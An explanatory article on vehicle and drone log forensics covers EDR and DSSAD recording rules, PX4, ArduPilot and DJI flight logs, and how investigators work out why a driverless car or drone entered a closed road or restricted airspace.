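# Event data recorders and log forensics: finding out why a car or drone entered a forbidden zone

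## The question investigators face and the machines they examine

An event data recorder (EDR) is a device in a car that saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. Drones keep a longer record, the flight log, which is a file of commands, sensor readings and status messages. Log forensics means preserving such records and reading them to find out why something happened. One of its tasks is to explain why a drone flew over an airport, or why a driverless car entered a freeway ramp that a road crew had closed.

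When a car or drone enters a forbidden zone, whoever was in control often took it there. But a driverless car has nobody at the wheel, and a drone's pilot may be two miles away looking at a tablet. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) uses a drone in restricted airspace as a test case and gives three possible explanations: the pilot steered it there, a malicious third party did, or something technical failed, such as the drone's information about its own position. Real cases need a longer list, and to draw one up, an investigator has to know what counts as a forbidden zone and which parts of the machine a command or measurement passes through.

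### What makes a zone forbidden

A forbidden zone is any area that a vehicle may not enter. Airspace around a large airport is a familiar example, because a drone pilot needs authorisation from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before flying there. The FAA's *Operating Restrictions* defines a stricter category, the prohibited area, where nobody may fly without permission from the agency that uses the airspace.

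Other zones last only hours or days. A temporary flight restriction (TFR) closes a block of airspace to aircraft without permission, for example because of a wildfire or a meeting of heads of state. The FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* compares this to a city blocking off a street. Each TFR sets its own size, altitude, hours and exceptions, so a drone can be barred from airspace that an Army helicopter may enter, and the same airspace can reopen the next day.

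For cars, the equivalent is a closed freeway ramp. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when the US company's robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into freeway construction zones. Waymo filed the report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects. Signs and cones mark such a boundary on the road, but it may not appear in any database. California has begun to add electronic boundaries. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, describes rules that let local emergency officials send driverless-car companies a temporary "do not enter" zone. The companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

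An investigator first has to establish whether the entry broke a rule. Some signs appear to ban more than they do. According to the FAA's *No Drone Zone*, the zones that states and towns declare restrict only take-off and landing, so a drone that flies over one does not violate it.

### From the pilot's stick to the motors

A pilot commands a drone from a control station, which is a handheld controller, phone or computer. When the pilot moves a stick, the control station sends a radio message to a receiver on the drone. The receiver passes the message to the flight controller, the onboard computer that reads the sensors and sets motor speeds. The sensors include a receiver for satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. The drone sends its height, position and often video back to the pilot's screen.

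A person can plan a whole drone mission in advance with ground-station software, then leave the drone to fly it without manual control. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, a manual for a widely used open-source flight-control program, describes this kind of software.

Kacianka and colleagues use an invented log to show how an investigator would follow the chain. The pilot wants to go left, the control station sends the command, and the receiver logs its arrival. The flight controller calculates new motor speeds and cuts the left motor to 2.5 volts while the others stay at 5, and the satellite receiver then gives a new position. They also compare two shorter logs of a drone that ends up in restricted airspace on its left. In one log, "go left" commands keep arriving. In the other, only one command arrives, but the drone keeps going left. Their model drone hovers when it receives no command, so the repeated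 commands suggest that the pilot caused the violation, while the unexplained drift suggests that the machine did. They would then check the pilot, the remote control, the parts of the drone, and finally whether an attacker injected the command.

The method is sound, but the two logs prove less than they seem to. "No command" can mean a centred stick or a dead radio link, and many drones respond to them differently. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* warns that after the link drops, the vehicle keeps flying on the last known stick position until a timeout expires, so a few seconds of leftward flight without commands may involve no fault. The repeated commands are also ambiguous, because an attacker's transmitter could leave the same entries in the receiver's log. Only the control station's own record could show whether the pilot sent them. No log records the pilot's intention. Kacianka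 and colleagues had to write it into theirs by hand, and they note that an investigator who asks the pilot must accept that she might lie.

### From the road to the steering

In a driverless car, cameras, radar and laser scanners scan the road, and perception software turns their readings into objects such as lanes, trucks and cones. A stored map supplies what the sensors cannot see, such as where a ramp leads. A planner uses the objects and the map to pick a path and a speed, and the controls turn these into steering, braking and acceleration. These parts make up the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drives the car without a human and chooses the route to the passenger's destination.

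People still act on the chain at two points. One is when they set the map and the operating limits. According to NHTSA, when Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads, its interim remedy was to update the vehicle maps and tighten the weather limits, and every affected car had the change by April 20, 2026. A map error can reach a whole fleet through the same kind of update.

The other point is remote assistance, in which a distant human answers a driverless car's questions or advises it, without steering. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that staff can propose a path, which the car's software evaluates while it remains in control of the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that assistants do not watch cars continuously but respond to requests from the car, which can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of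 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to US centres and 250 to those abroad, in which time a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers roughly 4 and 7 metres respectively. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US operators in 2026, also treats the automated system as responsible for the driving and describes the assistants' role as "little-understood".

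An investigator of a drone incident would naturally start with the pilot's commands. That starting point may not work for a driverless car, which may have entered a closed ramp before any human saw the scene. If the car did send a request for help, the investigator needs records of the request, the response, and what the planner did with the response.

### Geofences and failsafes

Two safety functions are built on these chains, and people often mistake them for guarantees. A geofence is a boundary stored in software that the vehicle should not cross. A failsafe is an action the vehicle takes automatically when something goes wrong, such as losing the radio link. In PX4, the possible actions range from a warning to shutting off the motors, with hovering, returning home and landing in between. For most failsafes, PX4 by default first holds the drone in position for a set delay so that the pilot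 can step in.

In PX4's standard setup, a geofence breach triggers a failsafe action that starts only after the drone has crossed the line. If the fence lies exactly on the legal boundary, the drone will therefore enter the forbidden zone even when the failsafe works correctly. PX4's remedy is a second fence inside the first, with a margin of at least the stopping distance, *v*²/2*a* for speed *v* and braking rate *a*. A drone that flies at 12 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 24 metres, plus an allowance for wind and position error.

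A failsafe can also cause an entry. For example, a drone that loses its link may fly home in a straight line across a forbidden zone that nobody marked in its software. The law or a road crew sets the zone, but somebody has to copy it into the software as a geofence, and that copy can be late, wrong or missing.

### Eight explanations, often several at once

With the chains in view, the three answers for the drone grow to eight, and all eight have a counterpart on the road.

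| Explanation | Drone | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate entry | The pilot knows of the restriction and flies in | Staff send the car in, knowing that the road is closed |
| Operator mistake | The pilot misreads the map or never checks it | A remote assistant approves a path through the closure |
| Automation working as designed | The return-home flight crosses the zone | The planner ranks another hazard above the closure |
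| Wrong or missing zone data | The app lacks the new restriction | The map still has the ramp as open |
| Wrong position | The calculated position lies outside the zone while the drone is inside | The car's calculated position is on a parallel road |
| Failed part or software | A sensor dies or a program crashes | A camera dies or a program crashes |
| Injected command | An attacker's transmitter steers the drone | An intruder sends the car an instruction through its network |
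| False sensor signals | Fake satellite signals shift the calculated position | Fake signals or altered signs mislead the sensors |

The rows overlap. False satellite signals produce a wrong position, so an investigator who finds a wrong position must still find out what caused it. Distinguishing a failure from automation that works as designed is even harder. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its filing, Waymo attributed this to the system giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning problem and the second a perception problem, and the "and/or" leaves open how much each contributed. Nothing in the filing suggests that a part broke, but Waymo classed the behaviour as a defect present in all 3,871 vehicles under recall.

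A single flight into a forbidden zone can have several explanations. On the evening of September 21, 2017, a DJI Phantom 4 drone collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter off Staten Island, New York, inside a temporary flight restriction (TFR) for the United Nations General Assembly. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the pilot had deliberately flown the drone 2.5 miles away, far out of his sight. He had never heard of the TFR and relied on DJI's app to tell him where he could fly. The app showed no restriction because DJI had switched off its TFR function weeks earlier without telling customers, after a bug kept some users with permission from unlocking restricted areas. His tablet also had no mobile data connection. About a minute before the collision he pressed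 the return-home button, so the drone was flying itself when it hit the helicopter. The NTSB found no evidence of a mechanical or software problem with the drone.

The nine-minute flight involved a deliberate act, a mistake, missing zone data and automation working as designed. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the collision was the pilot's failure to see the helicopter and keep clear of it, because he had chosen to fly the drone out of his sight. It listed his incomplete knowledge of the rules as a contributing factor. The missing warning matters more in explaining why the drone was inside the restriction than in explaining the collision.

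The question is also harder than it looks, because two faults can each be enough to prevent a warning. The usual test for a cause is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. If DJI had left the function on, the offline tablet would probably still have shown no warning, unless the pilot had connected it to the internet earlier, while the restriction was in force. If the tablet had been online, there would still have been no warning, because the function was off. The simple test therefore wrongly implies that neither fact caused the warning's absence. Kacianka and colleagues cite the philosophers' version of this problem, in which a prisoner facing two riflemen would have died even if one of them had not shot. Structural causal models, which are formal maps of what depends on what, exist partly to handle such cases.

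### Cause, responsibility and liability

Finding the cause of an incident does not settle who is responsible or who is liable. Kacianka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cleaning robot left in a room with a vase that is later found broken. The cause might be the robot, a cat that came in by the window, or an earthquake. Responsibility concerns people and organisations. It might fall on the owner, if the robot was unfit for rooms with fragile objects, or on the manufacturer, if it sold the robot for such rooms without any means of detecting a vase. Liability is the legal duty to answer for the damage, and courts decide it. If an attacker hijacked the robot and nobody can trace him, attention shifts to whether the manufacturer secured it properly and whether the owner installed the updates. The same distinctions apply when a vehicle enters a forbidden zone. In the New York case,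 the lack of a warning in the app helps explain why the pilot did not know about the restriction, yet the NTSB still held that drone pilots are responsible at all times for complying with airspace restrictions. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka (2021) cautions against stopping at the pilot, since "pilot error" is often a complex interplay of humans and technical systems.

### Who investigates, and what they want

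The bodies that investigate these events want different things from the same records. A safety board wants to prevent the next accident. Under the federal regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, NTSB investigations are not conducted to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The U.S. Code keeps every part of the Board's reports out of civil suits for damages, although the Board also publishes a factual report that a court may admit. Not assigning blame helps the Board obtain evidence. Companies can join an investigation as parties, and the form their representatives sign forbids them to withhold any relevant information. But AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, by a lawyer writing for a US pilots' association, points out that manufacturers routinely take part while pilots rarely see the evidence until the investigation is over.

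Regulators ask whether someone broke a rule and whether the operator should keep its permission. The FAA investigates every reported TFR violation, with sanctions that range from a warning to the loss of a pilot's certificate. California's DMV can limit a driverless fleet's size, location and speed. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that included three cars entering a construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Police look for an offender, but a driverless car has no driver to ticket, so under California's new rules officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

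A company investigating its own vehicles wants to fix the fault and resume service. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May entries, began updating its software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25, a week before the date on its recall filing. It had the data to move that fast because it owns every car in the recall, and it also wrote the regulator's account of the cause. Litigants come last and need the most specific answer, because they must identify a defendant whose conduct caused the loss. Since they cannot use the NTSB's conclusions, they have to build their case from the underlying records, which usually belong to somebody with a stake in the outcome. Even the NTSB, in the New York case, worked from flight logs handed over by the drone's pilot, whom it had found through a serial number on a motor recovered from the helicopter.

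## What recorders in cars keep

Regulators have set a minimum for what recorders in cars keep, and it grew out of crash research. An event data recorder (EDR) helps to show how fast a car was going and whether anyone braked before an impact, so a car that drives into a closed road and hits nothing may leave no EDR record. Some automated cars also carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which shows when the automated system was driving. For the rest, investigators depend on logs that companies keep for their own purposes.

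### From buffer to locked record

In many cars the EDR is a function of the airbag control module, the computer that triggers the airbags. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets out how EDRs must work in cars and vans. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree common vehicle rules. While the car runs, the EDR writes readings such as speed and brake status into volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. New readings replace the oldest, so the memory holds only the last few seconds.

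A trigger interrupts this cycle when the car's forward or sideways speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag, a similar single-use restraint, or a pedestrian-protection device outside the cabin deploys. The EDR then saves the buffered seconds of data and measurements of the crash itself in permanent memory. It times every reading from "time zero", roughly the instant the impact begins to change the car's speed.

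If an airbag fires in a crash, the EDR locks the record so that no later event can overwrite it. A milder impact usually leaves an unlocked record. The permanent memory must have room for at least three events, and once it is full, new events normally replace the oldest unlocked ones. If a car clips a barrier and stays in use, its next few impacts can therefore overwrite the record of the first.

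The American counterpart is 49 CFR Part 563, which NHTSA issued in 2006 for passenger cars and other light vehicles up to 3,855 kg. A US delegate described it as the foundation for Regulation 160, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The EU has required an EDR in every new car and van since 2024, according to *EDR*, a guide by the data logger maker CSS Electronics. Part 563, by contrast, only sets standards for recorders that manufacturers choose to fit. Nearly all manufacturers fit one, and one US safety group puts the share of vehicles with an EDR above 99 percent.

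### What the record leaves out

The pre-crash part of a Regulation 160 record consists of about twenty signals, sampled twice a second for the five seconds before time zero. They include speed, accelerator, brake, steering angle and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning), plus the status of functions such as emergency braking, cruise control and lane-departure warning. During the crash, the EDR samples the change in velocity 100 times a second for up to 250 milliseconds. It also records when each airbag fired and who was wearing a seat belt.

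The regulation excludes the car's position, the date and time, the driver's identity, the vehicle identification number, audio and video. This is a serious gap when investigating entry into a forbidden zone, because the record doesn't show whether the car was on a closed ramp. An investigator has to work backwards from the known point of impact, multiplying speed by time to get distance. The only indication of when the crash happened is a counter of how many times the car has been switched on. If it read 4,212 at the crash and 4,215 at the download, somebody switched the car on three times in between.

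The timing of the pre-crash samples is also imprecise. A reading labelled "one second before" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the impact and the impact itself. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car covers 33 metres in 1.1 seconds.

Several signals also assume a human driver. Regulation 160 defines the throttle signal as the acceleration the driver requests, and the brake signal shows whether somebody pressed the pedal. In a driverless car, the software may brake hard without anyone touching the pedal, so an investigator could misread the record as showing no braking. The UN expert group on recorders has not yet decided what an EDR in an automated car should store. In February 2026 it postponed the decision until it had analysed the overlap with the DSSAD, according to meeting summaries on GlobalAutoRegs.

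### Five seconds or twenty

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule published in December 2024, lengthens the pre-crash record from 5 seconds at 2 samples a second to 20 seconds at 10. The agency's own research had found that 5 seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or where a car leaves the road. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the change extends the record from 150 metres of road with a sample every 15 metres to 600 metres with a sample every 3.

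Suppose a car passes a closure sign at that speed and hits a parked road roller 400 metres past the sign, about 13 seconds later. A five-second record starts 250 metres past the sign and misses the entry, while a 20-second record starts 200 metres before the sign and shows whether the car slowed or swerved as it went in.

UN Regulation 169, the equivalent of Regulation 160 for buses and trucks, already requires the longer window. According to CSS Electronics, recorders that follow it keep data from 20 seconds before an event to 10 seconds after, and sample speed four times a second.

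| Rule | Vehicles | Before time zero | Samples per second | Road covered at 30 m/s | Distance between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 563, as issued in 2006 | US light vehicles with an EDR | 5 s | 2 | 150 m | 15 m |
| Part 563, as amended in 2024 | US light vehicles with an EDR | 20 s | 10 | 600 m | 3 m |
| UN Regulation 160 | Cars and vans | 5 s | 2 | 150 m | 15 m |
| UN Regulation 169 | Buses and trucks | 20 s | 4 | 600 m | 7.5 m |

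American cars will take years to catch up. The 2024 rule set a deadline of September 1, 2027 for every new vehicle with an EDR, but manufacturers petitioned against it, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced the deadline with a phase-in. A quarter of each manufacturer's vehicles must comply from September 1, 2028, half from that date in 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from 2031. Small-volume manufacturers have until 2032, and firms that build vehicles in stages or alter them have until 2033. Since older cars stay on the road, investigators will be reading five-second records well into the 2030s.

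The argument over the delay was mainly about the buffer. If a crash cuts the car's power, the airbag module has to finish writing to permanent memory using energy stored in capacitors, and 20 seconds of data takes longer to write than five. The suppliers' association MEMA told NHTSA that larger capacitors would affect circuit boards, housings and mounting spaces, and might even require new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the group behind the 99 percent figure, replied that the change needs minor software work and a little more memory. It is probably right about the memory, but that does not answer the objection about backup power. Because Part 563 lets carmakers leave the EDR out, their association could also warn that the 2027 date might push some of them to disable it.

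The UN group is moving the same way. In March 2026 it chose 10 samples a second over 2 for the next version of Regulation 160, although industry objected to the burden. UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* schedules that version for March 2027. In May the UK transport department gave the group an example from an NTSB investigation, in which the car's warnings to its driver lasted too long for a five-second record to hold: a 5-second alert, an 8-second alert, and then a third telling the driver to put hands on the wheel.

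### No crash, no record

A longer record does not help if nothing triggers it. The threshold, a speed change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds, is a deceleration of about 15 metres per second squared, or 1.5 g. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can provide about 1 g, so even a full emergency stop in front of a barrier does not reach the threshold. Hitting a cone does not reach it either, because a two-tonne car that strikes a 5 kg cone at 30 metres per second loses only about 0.3 km/h. To lose 8 km/h, the car would have to hit and push along an object weighing about 160 kg.

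Under Regulation 160's triggers, a car that drives between cones into a closed lane leaves no record in its EDR unless it strikes something heavy. An empty EDR is therefore weak evidence about whether a car entered a closed road, because the recorder would be empty whether the car stayed out or drove through at full speed. This matters in cases such as Waymo's May 2026 entries into forbidden zones in the San Francisco Bay Area.

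Recorders in trucks and buses are more useful because they also save data when there is no collision. The triggers in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 169 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024) include firm braking (a deceleration above 3.25 metres per second squared for at least 0.7 seconds), an intervention by the anti-lock brakes, emergency braking system or stability control, and the "last stop". A last stop occurs when the vehicle stands still for 20 seconds, or when it stops and the driver sets the parking brake or turns off the main switch. A truck that enters a closed road and stops at the barrier should therefore leave a record of its last 20 seconds of driving.

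That record can be overwritten, however, because the recorder must hold at least five events but locks only those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. A delivery truck that makes five more stops could lose the relevant event in a single morning. In the EU, the rule has applied to new types of heavy vehicle only since January 7, 2026, and it will cover all new heavy vehicles from January 7, 2029, according to a paper from the Council of the EU (2024).

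### Who was driving

UN Regulation 157 requires a DSSAD in cars with automated lane keeping, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway while a human stays ready to take over. The DSSAD logs events such as the system switching on or off, requests that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, and manoeuvres that bring the car to a safe stop. Each entry has a date and a time to the second. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

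For investigating entry into a forbidden zone, the DSSAD record has two advantages over an EDR. It does not depend on a crash, and it includes the time of each event, so an investigator can match it with traffic camera footage or a road crew's log. But it does not record the car's path between events. Its time stamps are also only to the second, and a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. If the driver took over just as the car passed the cones, the DSSAD alone may not show whether the human or the system drove through them.

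In 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose was to monitor safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control. People could also use the data to decide liability, but that was not the primary goal, according to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022).

A record of when the automated system was on or off is of limited use for a robotaxi. No human on board can take over, so it is usually obvious who was driving. Investigators need to know why the system took the closed ramp, and the on and off times contain almost nothing about that.

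### What the June 2026 rules add

On June 24, 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle before sale, while Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after a global regulation is adopted, each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of it, or reports in writing why it cannot, so the vote did not itself change American law.

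Every vehicle under the new rules must have a DSSAD, according to UN News (2026). The UN group's guidance document, which contributed to the rules, describes two kinds of data. The first is the familiar list of time-stamped events, extended to cover the system's fallback responses and its exits from the operational design domain (the roads and conditions for which the manufacturer has declared the system fit). The second is a time series of closely spaced readings around a trigger such as a collision. These readings include the car's motion and information from its sensors.

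The event list may help explain why a car entered a closed road, because a construction zone may lie outside the operational design domain, but the software can log an exit from that domain only if it detects one. If the software misclassifies a closed ramp as open, the DSSAD records no exit, and the missing entry is a clue to what the system failed to recognise.

The time series will probably include camera images. In April 2026 a proposal to amend the draft UN regulation made these images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, and in May the amendments in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) gave the same interval for the global regulation. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, the images show the last 210 metres of road before the trigger. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the recording provisions changed again shortly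 before the vote, so an investigator should check the interval in the adopted text.

#### Detected objects

Images show what was on the road, but an investigator also needs the list of objects that the perception software reported. Comparing the two helps in cases like Waymo's May entries, where the company's filing left open how much planning and perception each contributed. If cones appear in the images but not in the object list, perception failed, and if they appear in both, the investigator looks next at the planner.

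The rules on recording detected objects were in dispute in early 2026. In February the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed new wording on "detected objects" and on how precise the data should be, and the expert group approved definitions at that month's session. Manufacturers and suppliers were pressing their own amendments. Their general complaint is about the volume of data. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, argues that excessive data retention would needlessly inflate cloud storage costs. That is a fair point about video, but a list of objects takes far less space, and it is the part of the record that distinguishes a perception failure from a planning failure. Its usefulness for investigating entry into closed roads will depend largely on whether the definition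 covers cones, barriers and signs as well as other road users.

#### A trigger for near misses

The other dispute is about what should start a time series when there is no crash. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a time-to-collision trigger. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal beside a position paper on the idea from OICA, the carmakers' world association, and CLEPA. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car approaching a stopped truck at 30 metres per second from 60 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. The DSSAD would save the data when this time fell below some threshold, whether or not an impact followed.

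The group left near misses to a second phase of work, and in March 2026 it noted that the concepts and their contribution to safety still needed clarifying. A trigger based on time to collision might not solve the closed-road problem anyway. A car that drives between the cones into an empty lane is not approaching anything, so the time to collision never drops. If the car calculates that time from its own perception, an obstacle that the software missed will not set off the trigger.

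The industry wants fewer recording triggers for trucks and buses. The new rules base their recording thresholds on those of the EDR, and OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) objects that last stops, safety-system interventions and sudden decelerations are unreliable signs of a crash. It also calls the deceleration trigger too sensitive if the recorder has to store months of time series. The associations would rely on a detected collision, together with either the airbag trigger or a new independent one. This is reasonable for recording crashes, since trucks brake hard every day, but it would remove triggers that might have saved the data when a vehicle entered a forbidden zone without crashing.

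### China's recorder and the quiet entry

China's mandatory standard for recorders, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024), took effect on January 1, 2026 for new models that apply for approval. The 2023 draft applied to systems at Level 3 and above, according to IGARR's *China* (2023). At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions and a human takes over on request.

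The standard allows two designs. A Type I recorder saves events, much like the DSSAD and EDR combined, and adds a category for collision risk. It must record whenever the automated system requests braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. Unlike an EDR trigger, this one responds to the software's request, before any impact. A car travelling at 30 metres per second takes 90 metres to stop when braking at that rate. If it recognises a barrier less than 90 metres away, it must request harder braking to stop in time, and that request creates a record.

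A Type II recorder saves data for as long as the automated system is active. Type II is compulsory for buses and trucks, while manufacturers of cars and vans may choose either type. Of the minimum records described here, only the Type II record should capture an automated vehicle that misidentifies a closed road as open and enters it without incident. A Type I car could drive the length of the closure without a collision or a hard-braking request, and its recorder would then save only time-stamped events.

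### What operators keep for themselves

All of these records are much smaller than the data an automated car produces. The pre-crash part of a Regulation 160 record contains roughly 250 values, while a single frame from a two-megapixel camera contains two million pixels. Operators' logs can include camera, radar and laser data, the list of detected objects, the paths the planner considered and the messages exchanged with remote assistance. Waymo uses logs like these to review its cars' entries into closed roads, and an EDR could not replace those logs.

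Companies do not keep everything, however. *Review on Advanced Autonomous Driving Data Acquisition and Storage Technology*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), concludes that existing methods produce redundant, noisy, low-quality data. It describes an alternative based on Tesla's shadow mode, in which the software runs in the background while a human drives and the car saves data selectively. This suits engineers who want to improve a driving system, but an uneventful minute before a wrong turn, which they would treat as noise, may be an investigator's best evidence of how the software classified the road.

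A recorder that logs continuously cannot miss an event because someone set the trigger threshold wrongly. This is CSS Electronics' main argument for a logger that keeps a rolling window of data, such as the last six months, and lets software find the events afterwards. The company sells the device and so has an interest in the comparison, but the argument holds. Continuous logging needs more storage, and the rolling window still overwrites old data, though more slowly.

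Access to the data is the harder problem. The EU requires manufacturers to make EDR crash data available through the car's diagnostic port or, if a crash has destroyed the port, directly from the recorder. The larger logs are usually stored on the manufacturer's servers or in a format that only the manufacturer can decode. In litigation over a Tesla crash, the plaintiffs' expert had to recover data from the car's computer. The manufacturer also decides how long to keep these logs, unless a law or court order requires otherwise.

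## What drones and their controllers record

Most drones log the whole flight without needing a crash to trigger recording, so a drone that crosses an airport boundary and lands safely has usually recorded the crossing. The contents of the log depend on the manufacturer or, for a home-built drone, on whoever chose the settings. A phone, a camera card, a company's servers and receivers on the ground may also hold records of parts of the flight.

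| Record | What it holds | How often | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller's log | Sensor readings, pilot inputs, flight mode, often motor outputs | Tens to hundreds of entries a second | Whoever has the drone and can decode the file |
| File in the app or control station | Position, status, battery level and warnings | Typically several entries a second | Whoever has the phone or controller |
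| Camera card | Photos and video, often with time and position | Once per photo or video file, sometimes throughout a video | Whoever has the card |
| Cloud account | Copies of the app's file, account details | As in the original file | The account holder, or others through the company or a court |
| Remote ID broadcast | Identity and position of the drone, position of the pilot | Once a second | Anyone in range with a receiver at the time |
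| Radar or radio receiver | A track, or the direction of a signal | From several times a second to every few seconds | Whoever runs the equipment |

### Open-source logs

PX4 and ArduPilot are the two main open-source flight-control programs, so an investigator can read their code to find out what each log field means.

ArduPilot writes its log to the flight controller's memory card. By default, this log starts only when somebody arms the motors. It contains the stick positions that the drone received, the outputs to the motors, and each change of flight mode with a code for the reason. The ground-station program can save a separate telemetry log of the radio messages it exchanges with the drone.

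PX4 saves its onboard log in a format called ULog. Each file starts with a description of its layout and a list of the drone's settings, followed by time-stamped messages. The file also marks dropouts, gaps where the memory card could not keep up, so an investigator can tell lost data from a sensor that stopped reporting. Because the timestamps count from power-on, the investigator has to get the time of day from the satellite navigation data.

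Both programs log setpoints, the values the controller is trying to reach. If a drone drifts over a boundary while its position setpoint stays outside the zone, the investigator looks for a fault or strong wind. If the setpoint itself moved into the zone, the investigator tries to find out who or what moved it.

In *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV*, Kumar and Kothari (2023) tried this kind of investigation on a 2.36 kg quadcopter with a Pixhawk flight controller running PX4. They sent it on a simulated spying mission over an airfield at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, intercepted it partway through and then examined it as evidence.

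A drone's battery can help limit the search for its launch point even when the log is missing. In one case, the voltage had dropped from 16.8 volts when fully charged to 16.2, which was converted to 23.34 watt-hours of energy used. The four motors drew 94 watts each and the telemetry radio 5, or 381 watts in all, so the drone could have flown for 220 seconds, covering 441 metres at 2 metres per second. The log later showed a flight of 146 seconds and 295 metres.

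An estimate 50% longer than the real flight is still useful as an outer limit, but it depends heavily on the assumed speed. The drone's settings allowed 5 metres per second during a mission, and at that speed it would cover 1.1 kilometres in the same 220 seconds.

The flight controller's internal memory still held the planned mission. The drone was to climb to 10 metres, follow the runway, and slow down on the taxiway. It would then stop at several points at the edge of the tarmac, facing south for five seconds at each to take pictures, before returning to its launch point. The settings showed that the builder had left the geofence failsafe off, and that the drone would fly home after two seconds without a signal from the pilot's transmitter.

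A stored plan with waypoints inside a forbidden zone is strong evidence against drift or pilot error, although it does not identify who loaded the plan. The ULog file from the memory card showed how much of the mission the drone had flown. The flight path ended near waypoint 10, where the researchers had caught the drone. The first entry came about 481 seconds after power-on, so the drone had been on for about eight minutes before anyone armed it. The camera's photos had no positions attached, but the researchers could match their time stamps to the log.

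Kumar and Kothari had built the drone themselves and left logging on. Someone building a drone to enter a forbidden zone could switch logging off. In that case, Kumar and Kothari suggest checking the satellite receiver, which often has its own memory.

### DJI's two files

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, uses proprietary formats. Its drones store a DAT file on board, and its phone app writes a TXT file that, despite its name, is not plain text. In *DROP (DRone Open source Parser) your drone*, Clark, Meffert and colleagues (2017) worked out much of the structure of both files using a DJI Phantom III Standard. They reset the drone and its tablet, flew twice over their campus while noting times and flight patterns by hand, and then extracted the data.

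The DAT file consists of short packets. One type holds position, altitude, velocity, acceleration and compass readings, another holds the stick inputs, and a third gives the flight status, such as hovering or going home. The format also has a packet for the speed and load of each motor, but the Phantom III Standard does not fill it in, so even two drones from the same maker can leave different evidence.

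DJI had encrypted the packets only weakly. The key is the remainder when the packet's tick number, a count from the drone's internal clock, is divided by 256. For tick 970,326 the key is 86. The software combines every byte with that key using "exclusive or", and repeating the operation restores the original. The tick number is stored unencrypted in the same packet, so anyone who knows the method can read the file.

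Clark and colleagues built this into a free program, DROP, and compared it with DatCon, an anonymous hobbyist's tool from which they had learned much of the format. Even at its highest setting of 200 rows a second, DatCon left out one record in five, which implies that the drone was logging about 250 a second. They also tested both programs on 13 files they had made, most of them deliberately damaged. Where a position packet was corrupt, DROP left the row out, while DatCon often printed zeros, which a careless reader could mistake for a real position in the Atlantic off West Africa, at latitude zero and longitude zero. When they replaced a packet's contents with random bytes, both programs printed the resulting values as if they were real data.

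The two DJI files are most useful together. The name of the TXT file gives the date and time the flight began, and its last 190 bytes include serial numbers for the camera, the battery, the drone's motion sensor and the remote control's circuit board, which link a particular remote control to a particular drone. DROP pairs the files by looking for the same flight time in both and checking whether the positions agree to five decimal places of a degree, or about a metre. Once the files are paired, the TXT file provides the time of day for events in the DAT file. This method can confuse two flights over nearly the same route.

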